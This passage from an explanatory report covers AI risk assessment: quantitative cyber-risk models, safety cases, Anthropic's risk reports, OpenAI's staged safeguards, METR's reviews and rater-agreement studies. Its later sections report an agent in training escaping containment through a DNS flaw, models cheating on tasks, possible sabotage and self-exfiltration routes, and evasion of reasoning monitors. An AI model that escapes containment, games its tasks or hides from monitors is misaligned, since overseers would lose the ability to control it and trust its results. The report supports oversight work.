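| Amateur | Small firms and regional banks; phishing to redirect payments | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with sensitive data; theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium firms; stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Banks and online services; flooding them with traffic | Higher |
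| Criminal group of about ten | Small and medium firms; ransomware | Higher |
| Criminal group of about ten | Large firms; ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state hackers | Regional power company; sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state hackers | Major power company; sabotage | Higher |
| Top state hackers | Weapons contractor; espionage | Lower |

The estimates were significantly higher still for the hypothetical model. Those estimates are probably more relevant now, since models such as Astra are far more capable than anything available in 2025. In some scenarios, AI raised the estimates mostly by increasing the number of attackers, and in others by improving the chance of success or increasing the damage per attack.

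The two decreases are doubtful. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, and this alone can lower the mean. For example, a baseline ransom estimate of $50,000 at the lowest, $100,000 as a best guess and $1 million at the highest has a mean of about $242,000. If a simulated expert keeps the lowest value and the best guess but cuts the highest to $250,000, the mean falls to about $117,000.

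SaferAI compared estimates from human experts and Claude for ransomware attacks on small firms. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and 15% at most. Claude's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the experts'. These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be less than 3% of the human one. In the actual results, the increase in total risk based on the experts' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on Claude's.

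Nobody knows which is more accurate, but the difference matters because eight of the nine scenarios depend on Claude's estimates. The direction of the results is more believable than their size. Murray and colleagues say these totals may be systematically too low and advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

The human panel also disagreed considerably. Estimates of quantities varied much more than estimates of probabilities, and they spread out further when the experts had to imagine more capable AI. Some experts consistently gave wider ranges when their answers were far from everyone else's, as they usually should, but others hardly did. One expert's figure was a third of the baseline, and the expert apparently hadn't taken the baseline into account. No single parameter caused most of the uncertainty in the total, so better data on just one wouldn't reduce it much.

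The models may still be useful for deciding where to defend. In the scenario that the human experts estimated, attackers without AI fail more often when trying to gain administrator rights than when trying to move through the network. Attackers with late-2025 AI fail more often when trying to move through the network. A security team could use this to decide what to monitor more closely, even if it doubted the dollar totals.

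### Estimating in broad bands

Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the approach that nuclear engineers use, in a different way. According to Murray and colleagues, they place likelihood in bands of odds that span orders of magnitude, and combine it with severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, in a ten-level matrix. They estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario from three probabilities:

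P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

For example, multiplying 80%, 5% and 1% gives 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. An assessor might record this as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". If the chance of misuse were 10% instead of 5%, the result would be 1 in 1,250, which is in the same band. The assessor therefore doesn't have to defend choosing 5% over 10% when the evidence can't support that choice.

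Each band corresponds to a range of probabilities, so assessors don't have to do arithmetic on ranks. But the bands are too coarse for some purposes. A safeguard that halved the risk could leave it in the same band, so the rating would show no improvement.

Wisakanto and colleagues also search for hazards more widely than SaferAI, which starts from selected attacks. They work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting on the world and possible areas of impact. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors look for harm from incompetence as well as competence, and trace each path forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. This makes them less likely to miss an unfamiliar danger, but Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. A developer could reasonably use the bands to sort a long list and keep the detailed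 modelling for the few risks that might affect a release.

### Too few incidents to learn from

A fair criticism is that many of the inputs are guesses. Cybersecurity has decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws, but victims often don't report attacks, and attackers rarely publish their failures, which modellers need to calculate a success rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that there is no comparable database for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

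The absence of past attacks puts a rough upper limit on their rate. For example, if a certain kind of attack has not occurred in 30 years, a rate above about one every ten years is unlikely. But this limit applies only to past conditions, and the assessment is meant to find out how AI changes them.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes starting with expert judgement and updating it as evidence arrives, using Bayesian networks. These are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others, so new observations change the estimates throughout the network. SaferAI also uses Bayesian networks, but it had not yet tested its models against real incidents when it published its post. One of its ransomware models predicts a substantial increase in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Security companies should be able to see such an increase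 in their data. Its clear absence would be evidence against the model, but an increase would be harder to interpret because AI and criminals' tactics are changing at the same time.

No such test is available for catastrophes that have never happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the results stay stable when the inputs change, and whether the same parameters remain the most important. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but not that it is correct.

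### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplying probabilities can also give a wrong estimate if the steps are connected. Suppose an attack has two stages and attackers succeed at each half the time. If the stages are independent, 25% of attacks succeed. If both depend on the same skill, attackers who pass the first stage will nearly always pass the second, so close to 50% of attacks succeed.

SaferAI asks experts for the chance of each stage given that the attacker has completed the one before. This accounts fairly well for dependence between the stages of an attack, provided that the experts answer the conditional question. It doesn't account for links between an attack's success and outside factors, such as the number of attackers. If AI doubles the success rate and the higher profits then attract twice as many groups, the damage quadruples rather than doubles. Defenders may also spend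 more on security when their losses grow. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed and assume that attackers have got past the AI model's safeguards, both of which could make the estimates too high.

Modellers could include relationships between parameters, but they would have to estimate each one separately. Five parameters have 10 possible pairs, and ten have 45. A poor estimate of how two parameters are related could distort the risk estimate more than leaving the relationship out.

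In the discussion below *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one critic goes further and argues that SaferAI should describe the AI model to cybersecurity experts and ask them how much damage to expect in total, instead of multiplying dozens of small estimates. The experts would then allow for profits, defences and government intervention without needing a formula that includes them. The critic adds that if experts agree on the small questions but not on the total, the organisers' formula obscures the disagreement.

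SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. It also wants to know where the risk comes from, which it couldn't learn from a single total. But it concedes that the gains from narrow questions may disappear when it combines the answers. The critic's point seems strong for estimating the total and weaker for finding bottlenecks. SaferAI would like to use both methods and compare them. This seems well worth $10,000, because a large gap between the two totals would mean that the formula or the experts had missed something important.

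If testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately hides it, all the estimates based on its test scores will be too low, which could affect every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty in their models if they included it.

### False precision

A figure such as $120,000 looks more certain than it is, and adding detail to the model can increase this false certainty. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop participants doubted that the available data justified more complex models. The participants favoured combining several kinds of weak evidence to get at least the order of magnitude right. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the models give different totals but the same safeguard helps most in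 each, a developer can still act on that result.

How precise an estimate must be depends on the decision. If a second check that costs $10,000 a year would halve the errors that officers miss, it would prevent $12,000 of harm at an error rate of 0.1% and $240,000 at 2%. The check is worth buying at any rate in that range, so the lender can decide without knowing the rate. But the lender does need to know the rate to determine whether the harm from the tool stays below a limit of $100,000.

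To show that a model's risk is below a numerical limit, a developer needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. But current methods cover only some of the ways harm could happen, and SaferAI's method also tends to understate rare events that cause extreme damage. Jackson and colleagues therefore say that many of today's estimates may amount to lower bounds. An estimate above the limit is a good reason to hold a model back if the estimate's assumptions are sound, but an estimate below the limit is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. A developer that wants to use a low estimate in a safety case should compare the top of the estimate's range with the limit and leave room for the scenarios it didn't model.

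## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Even with a risk tier for its loan tool, a list of scored hazards and an estimate of the yearly harm, the lender still has to decide whether to use the tool, and no one of these results is enough to decide that. The tier sets the amount of scrutiny, the scores rank hazards against each other, and the estimate depends on inputs that may be wrong. The developer of the language model has the same difficulty with its test results.

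The remaining approach is to write out the reasoning from the evidence to the decision in enough detail for others to challenge it. Engineers call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits a safety case to a particular context, so one written for the loan tool when an officer makes each decision wouldn't cover the same tool making decisions alone.

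Supporters of this approach think the developer should have to show that a model is safe, rather than outsiders having to show that it is dangerous. A written argument also lets critics reject a particular step and explain what follows, whereas they could only accept or distrust a bare score of 6.8. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

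### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has five main parts:

- The claim is what the authors want readers to accept. They usually split a large claim into smaller ones.
- The argument explains why the smaller claims, taken together, establish the larger one.
- The evidence supports the smallest claims. It may include test results, records of use and expert reviews.
- Assumptions are statements that the authors rely on without testing them.
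- Doubts are reasons why a claim might be false or a piece of evidence misleading.

The lender estimated earlier that wrongful refusals would cost applicants $120,000 a year, which is over its limit of $100,000. Suppose it adds a second check that halves the errors that officers miss, which cuts the expected cost to $60,000. The lender wants to show that the cost will stay below the limit even if its estimates are somewhat too low.

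Its top claim is that wrongful refusals will cost applicants less than $100,000 next year. The argument is that the cost equals the number of applications times the error rate, the share of errors that staff miss and the average loss. If each of these stays within an upper limit, the cost can't exceed:

40,000 × 0.6% × 18% × $2,200 = $95,040

Five statements have to be true for this to work:

| Statement | Support | Doubt |
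|---|---|---|
| Claim: the tool wrongly recommends refusing at most 0.6% of applicants | 100 errors in 20,000 past applications (0.5%) | Next year's applicants may send different kinds of documents |
| Claim: staff miss at most 18% of those errors | Staff missed 75 of 500 planted errors in a trial (15%) | Staff knew about the trial and may have read more carefully |
| Claim: a wrongly refused applicant loses at most $2,200 on average | Interviews with 200 such applicants (average $2,000) | Those who lost most may have declined an interview |
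| Assumption: at most 40,000 people apply | Last year's total | An advertising campaign could attract more |
| Assumption: the developer doesn't change the model | The licence contract | The contract allows urgent security updates |

A reviewer can now look for the weakest row, which is probably the second. If staff miss 30% of errors in ordinary work, the upper limit on the cost rises to $158,400 and the case fails. The reviewer could therefore ask the lender to plant errors again without telling anyone.

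The reviewer can also object that the top claim is too narrow. The cost could stay below $100,000 even if nearly all the wrongful refusals affected one ethnic group. The lender would need a separate claim about unequal treatment, with its own evidence.

### Why confidence falls along a chain of claims

Each row of the lender's table may look convincing, but the argument needs all five. Suppose the lender is 95% confident in each statement, and that the truth of one doesn't affect the others. Its confidence in all five is then:

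0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

So the lender should be only 77% confident in the whole argument. With ten such statements, it should be about 60% confident. To be 95% confident in an argument with five statements, it would need to be about 99% confident in each.

The other 23% is the chance that the argument has a false step, in which case the lender would need some other reason to think the tool acceptable. It isn't the probability that the tool will exceed the limit, because the tool could stay within the limit even if an assumption is false. If 41,000 people apply, for example, one of the assumptions is false, but the cost would still be at most about $97,400.

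Real claims are rarely independent. In this example, depending on how the five statements are related, the lender's confidence could be anywhere from 75%, if only one could fail at a time, to 95%, if they always failed together.

Authors can raise confidence by giving a second argument for the same conclusion. If each argument has a 77% chance of being sound and they have no weakness in common, there is only about a 5% chance that both are faulty. A developer might argue that its model isn't capable of a certain attack and that its safeguards would stop the attack anyway. But if both arguments rely on tests that the model can recognise, they could fail together, and the second would add much less than it seems to. A reviewer with little time should probably look for shared weaknesses first.

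### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic began publishing its reasoning in risk reports under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. These reports are similar to safety cases, in which a developer argues that the risk is acceptable in itself. In a risk report, however, Anthropic may acknowledge that a model poses significant risk and still argue that the benefits justify it.

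Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has publicly released and any internal model that could add significantly to the risk. Internal models that do large-scale research without human involvement always count. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model changes the previous analysis. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that an internal model belongs in the report.

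For each threat, the company describes how the harm could happen, what its tests found and which safeguards it uses. It then estimates the remaining risk, gives an overall assessment, and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also report notable departures from the safeguards it described last time, so readers can check whether it kept to them.

Anthropic's own experts draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too. This extra step is sensible because any company could easily use that argument.

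Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. External reviewers get a version with almost nothing removed, and publish their views on the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and their success shouldn't depend entirely on work for AI companies.

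A full external review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its leaders, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant. Many employees see the full report and could object, but an outsider can't compel a review.

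The timing of the review is another weakness. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The executives will usually have approved the report before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to finish the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

The first report under the policy was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February. (Another company-wide report followed in August.) It focused mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, and rated four threats:

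| Threat | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research speeds up progress dangerously | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Better-resourced groups make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Like most ratings given in words, this judgment is hard to prove wrong, so its value depends mostly on the reasoning behind it.

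### OpenAI's steps towards safety cases

In September 2026, after its models had escaped their test environments, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company called this an "aspirational north star". It doubted that it could match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power soon, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

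OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company manages a model's risk in three stages: research, use by staff, and possibly public release. OpenAI reviews the model and the safeguards before each move to a new stage. It may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. An internal safety advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

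A safety case would have to change from stage to stage because the safeguards do:

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Ordinary work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Training in good behaviour, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Outside customers' work | Training in good behaviour, automatic filters, investigation of misuse |

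OpenAI doesn't think it can rely on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm during research, so a safety case for this stage would have to show that the model can't escape and that someone would notice if it did. Once staff use the model in their work, the claim that it can't escape no longer applies, and the safety case would have to rely more on test results about the model's behaviour.

An incident on September 20 showed why such claims need separate evidence. An AI agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. The claim that the model couldn't reach the internet was false, but OpenAI did notice, as claimed. Its monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But 日本時事新聞 reports that it took 2.5 hours to stop the job.

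OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. Research jobs now stop automatically if monitors detect a connection to the internet, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop probably matters more in a case like this one, because the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order.

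### METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

METR has examined Anthropic's written arguments in detail. It first reviewed a separate document about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 committing sabotage, meaning acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen. For example, the model might deliberately do poor safety research, hide a flaw in code, poison the training data of future models, or copy itself out of the company's control.

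METR received the first version of the document on February 11, 2026, and sent Anthropic a draft review on February 25. Anthropic returned a revised version on March 3, and METR then published a separate review of each version. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review, because it covers the document as METR first received it.

In the original review, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly objected that the tests of the model's behaviour might not be sensitive enough, because the model might recognise that it was being tested.

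After the revision, METR also dropped two significant criticisms from its original review. One was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning as the source of dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training could produce them too. The other was that Anthropic should state more clearly which abilities sabotage requires, ideally as claims that a test could disprove. METR removed six minor criticisms as well, two of them about steps whose reasoning Anthropic had not explained.

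METR's updated review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covers the March 3 version of the report. METR saw the full text, including five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and a draft of an internal critique. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR considered the redactions reasonable, although it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The hidden material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

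METR judged Anthropic's four main claims as follows in the updated review:

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
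| The model's limited ability to reason secretly and plan far ahead, along with security and monitoring, makes ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agrees |

The second claim is of little use without the third, because an assessment that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. METR's agreement with the second claim therefore adds little reassurance while METR remains uncertain about the third.

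METR's uncertainty came partly from bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had used different equipment and checks for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. The missed cheating suggests that the assessment could have missed other problems, although cheating on a programming task is very different from plotting a catastrophe.

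METR's other major criticism concerned the evidence for what the model couldn't do. To show that the model couldn't replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought it could do so within three months, even with better tools. But three employees had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible, and all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misunderstood the question, but METR thought the follow-up might also have put pressure on them. It considered such a survey unlikely to detect dangerous new abilities reliably, and recommended tests that could put a firm upper limit on what the model can do.

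METR wanted Anthropic to train a model specifically to hide its reasoning and measure how well it could do so. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring when its written reasoning was turned off, and METR expected that Opus 4.6 could too. METR also recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it.

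Anthropic's private answers to METR sometimes helped its case and sometimes complicated it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 seemed much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

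METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. That is useful evidence against frequent problems, but weak evidence against rare ones or against a model that waits for a better opportunity. Anthropic also didn't have this evidence when it decided to release the model, so the case for release was weaker then than METR's final agreement might suggest.

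METR wasn't fully free to publish its findings. Anthropic could veto the whole review, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had changed its training. METR says none of its main conclusions depended on the removed information, and it wants future agreements to let Anthropic remove only sensitive details. Anthropic's new policy gives reviewers more freedom in compulsory reviews, letting them publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company.

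### METR's reviews of the section on automated research

METR was harsher about the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued there that catastrophic risk was very low because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research in any important field. In its original review, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

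Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its earlier research had also shown that people have trouble giving well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers, and other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

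METR also found a fault in the argument itself, which a better survey wouldn't have fixed. A model could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate all of it. For example, if a model did half of a team's work almost instantly, the team might finish its projects in half the time while keeping all its researchers. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, so showing that full automation is far away doesn't show that the threshold is far away too.

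METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field, led it to agree that the risk was very low. Anthropic appears to have reached the right conclusion with an inadequate argument. This matters because the company might use the same argument for a later model whose risk is not very low.

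After the original review, METR wrote an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make. It expected the public report to include the substance of those changes, though perhaps in different words, and promised a further review if any of the final changes materially affected its opinion. The finding of inadequate support comes from the original review, which METR again recommends that readers use.

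### Authors who want to release the model

The people who write these arguments work for a company that wants to release its model. They choose the claims, tests and wording, and they can keep looking for evidence until the case seems good enough. Anthropic's surveys illustrate this concern, since five employees moved from yes to no after a follow-up and a missing answer was counted as a no. Neither change shows bad faith, but both favoured the company's conclusion.

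A defender can reply that the other methods have the same problem, but it is harder to see. The owner of the loan tool can choose a low grade for severity, and the developer can set a capability threshold a little too high, while readers see only a number. When authors have to write down each step of their reasoning, critics can find the flaws in it. METR could criticise the staff survey because Anthropic had openly used it as a main piece of evidence, and Anthropic revised its sabotage report within a week of receiving METR's draft.

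This reply is a convincing argument for written cases over scores alone, but a less convincing reason to trust a release. After METR's criticism, Anthropic could improve the report by explaining a step better or removing an exaggerated statement, but neither change makes the model safer. A reader comparing two versions of a safety case should therefore check whether the developer ran new tests or added safeguards, or only changed the text.

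The reply also depends on the critic's access. METR could ask questions and read unredacted text, unlike most readers of the public version. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first organisations to assess its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest, dispute resolution and publication, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back may still have a reason to soften its criticism.

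Developers could reduce the bias further by deciding before the tests which results would make them abandon the argument. They could also ask a separate team to write the strongest case against release, and give the outside reviewer's comments to the executives before they decide whether to release the model. The last change seems the most valuable, because correcting a serious fault in the document after release comes too late to prevent the harm.

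## How consistent and accurate the ratings are

Two careful reviewers can give different ratings to the same safety case or the same hazards. If one rates the loan tool high-risk and the other medium-risk, the lender's managers can pick the rating they prefer. Before they rely on a rating, they need to know how closely assessors agree and whether the ratings are correct.

Reviewers can agree on a rating and still be wrong. Three reviewers might all rate a tool low-risk because they all trusted the same flawed test. But disagreement limits how accurate reviewers can be on average. When two reviewers put a tool in different tiers, at most one of them can be right, so if they agree on 60% of tools, their average accuracy is at most 80%.

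### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of consistency is exact agreement, the share of cases in which two assessors give the same rating. It can be misleadingly high when most cases belong in one category. Suppose two reviewers each rate 90 of 100 models low-risk and 10 high-risk. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 82 models. If they agree on 90, only five models are on both reviewers' high-risk lists.

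Researchers therefore use statistics that allow for chance or for real differences between cases:

- Cohen's kappa measures how far two assessors' agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. (In the example it is 0.44.)
- Fleiss' kappa does the same for more than two assessors.
- Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement among any number of assessors with the disagreement that chance would produce.
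- Gwet's AC2 also corrects for chance, but it is less sensitive to one category being much more common than the others.
- The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things scored, and not from the assessors.

Some of these statistics can count close ratings as partial agreement. With quadratic weights, a common choice, two ratings one step apart on a four-step scale count as 89% agreement. That is reasonable for a rough ranking, but it is too much credit if a single step decides whether a company may release a model.

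### Scores for threats and safeguards

Agreement was highest in the study of Google's payment protocol for shopping agents. One rater had assigned the AIVSS scores. To check them, Aviv and colleagues asked eight participants from universities and industry to answer the 11 CVSS questions and grade the ten agent features for a sample of 25 threats. The researchers then calculated the scores and bands from the answers.

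Each participant rated 15 threats, which gave 120 ratings in all. Of these, 111 (92.5%) fell in the same band as the original rating. The participants also agreed well with one another:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between pairs | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, quadratic weights | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |

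Agreement looks nearly perfect on AC2, the study's main statistic, partly because AC2 gives credit for near misses. Alpha also gives this credit, but its interval is so wide that the true agreement could be anywhere from moderate to almost perfect. The sample was small, with 25 threats, most of them rated by four people.

Two people could also answer many questions differently and still get the same band, since 4.0 and 6.9 are both Medium. The result is good evidence that trained people can reproduce AIVSS bands when someone has already described the threat. It is weaker evidence for using the exact scores to decide what to fix first, and it doesn't show that the original rater was right.

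*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) reports less agreement about the strength of safeguards. Two assessors examined fixed versions of KServe and vLLM, two open-source programs for running AI models. They graded 15 safeguards for each program, such as limits on users' requests and plans for handling incidents, on a scale from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade in 18 of 30 cases (60%), and Cohen's kappa was 0.41. For KServe, they agreed on only seven of the 15 safeguards.

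The assessors were within one grade of each other in 96.7% of cases, but two people choosing at random from four grades would be that close 62.5% of the time.

The two assessors disagreed mostly where documents described a control without proof that it was in place. For example, a project might say it scans its code for security flaws but have no automatic check that enforces this. For KServe, one assessor gave vulnerability scanning a 0 and the other a 2. When the evidence remained unclear after a second look, the assessors kept the lower grade. This rule is sensible for an audit because it leaves the project to supply the missing proof.

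Huang and colleagues' framework uses fixed rules to turn assessors' grades into ratings. A computer verified 302 properties of those rules, but not the grades themselves. Huang and colleagues expect differences of one grade to have little effect on the final ratings. This may be too optimistic, because the strength of a group of safeguards can depend on its weakest essential control, and any disagreement about that control then carries over in full to the group's strength.

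### Psychiatrists rating AI replies

Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from language models to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. They graded each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, empathy, and how clearly the model stated its limits. Every grade had a detailed description, and the psychiatrists had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

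The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures agreement between raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for individual factors. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Agreement was lowest on how clearly the model stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this factor, including 96% of those that a colleague gave a 4.

Interviews showed that the two psychiatrists were applying different standards. The stricter one gave a high grade only if the model reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging their grades gives a 3, which represents neither view. More practice with the scale probably wouldn't help much unless the psychiatrists first agreed on what a model should say.

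Experts disagreed somewhat more about replies on suicide and hallucinations, where the stakes are higher, than about replies on ADHD. Their grades differed from the average by about 0.60 points for the first two topics and 0.46 for ADHD.

The low ICC values don't necessarily mean that the assessors' grades were far apart, because the ICC will be low whenever most replies are about equally good. Jafari and colleagues also describe the harm scales in two opposite ways, with 5 as the best grade in one place and the most harmful in another. If the psychiatrists were confused about this too, some of their disagreement about harm came from misunderstanding the scale, but that wouldn't explain their disagreement about stating limits.

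The psychiatrists' grades for severity and likelihood were almost interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.914. If assessors have only one overall impression of danger, any method that multiplies severity by likelihood counts that impression twice.

### Classifying systems under the EU's AI Act

In *Tough Decisions?*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues tested in 2023 how consistently people could classify AI systems under a draft of the EU's AI Act. They asked 16 people, seven of them with legal backgrounds, to put eight systems into four classes: unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. Four of the systems were obvious cases, such as a spam filter, and four were hard, such as a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going for longer.

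Each person classified half the systems unaided and the other half with a set of guiding questions:

| | Unaided | With the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, hard cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

People were wrong about a third of the time even on the obvious cases. With the guiding questions, the number of correct answers rose only from 21 to 23 out of 32, which could easily be chance. On the hard cases, people agreed with each other less when they used the questions, perhaps partly because they read the same question differently.

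People still have trouble applying the final EU AI Act. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) observed 11 employees of a large industrial company as they classified their own AI systems with an online tool, and then had 67 others use it alone. Employees struggled with terms such as "safety component" and even "AI system". They also found it hard to tell whether their product needed an outside assessment under one of 20 other EU laws. Some answered the questions about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, although the questions were about its intended use. Each employee classified a different system, so Schnitzer and colleagues couldn't measure how often employees agreed with each other.

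appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) examined more than 100 AI systems used by companies, and Hanif and colleagues cite it for an estimate that about 40% of corporate systems may be hard to classify. The European Commission has since published guidance on the definition of an AI system, which should make some of them easier to classify.

### Why some assessors agree more than others

The studies gave their assessors very different tasks:

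| Study | What assessors judged | What the researchers fixed in advance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviv and colleagues | Features of an attack and an agent | The threat, the setting and the formula | High, on broad bands |
| Huang and colleagues | Strength of a control | The software version and the files that counted as evidence | Moderate |
| Hanif and colleagues | Legal class of a system | A short description and the draft law | Low |
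| Jafari and colleagues | Quality and safety of a reply | The text and a description of each grade | Poor |

Giving all raters the same fixed scenario removes one source of disagreement. Aviv and colleagues told participants how the payment system was set up, so nobody had to guess whether several agents shared the same tools. The psychiatrists, by contrast, had only the user's message to go on, so each could imagine a different person reading the reply.

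Written descriptions of each grade help as well, but the psychiatrists had those and still disagreed. The type of judgement probably matters more. Better evidence can settle a factual question, such as whether an attacker can reach a system over a network, but how directive an AI should be with a suicidal user is partly a question of values. Agreement also varied with the type of judgement in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), in which four people sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act. They agreed most on duties to keep documents, and least on requirements where they had to judge whether a source of risk was specific to AI.

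This explanation is still tentative, because the studies also differed in their statistics, their assessors and the width of their categories. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. None of the assessors rated a model's overall risk, which requires combining many judgements of both kinds.

The lender can still act on the explanation. It could ask reviewers how many of 500 planted errors the officers caught, instead of whether human oversight of the loan tool is "strong". It should have two people answer separately before they compare answers. If they still disagree about how bad a wrongful refusal is, its management should decide which standard applies and write it down.

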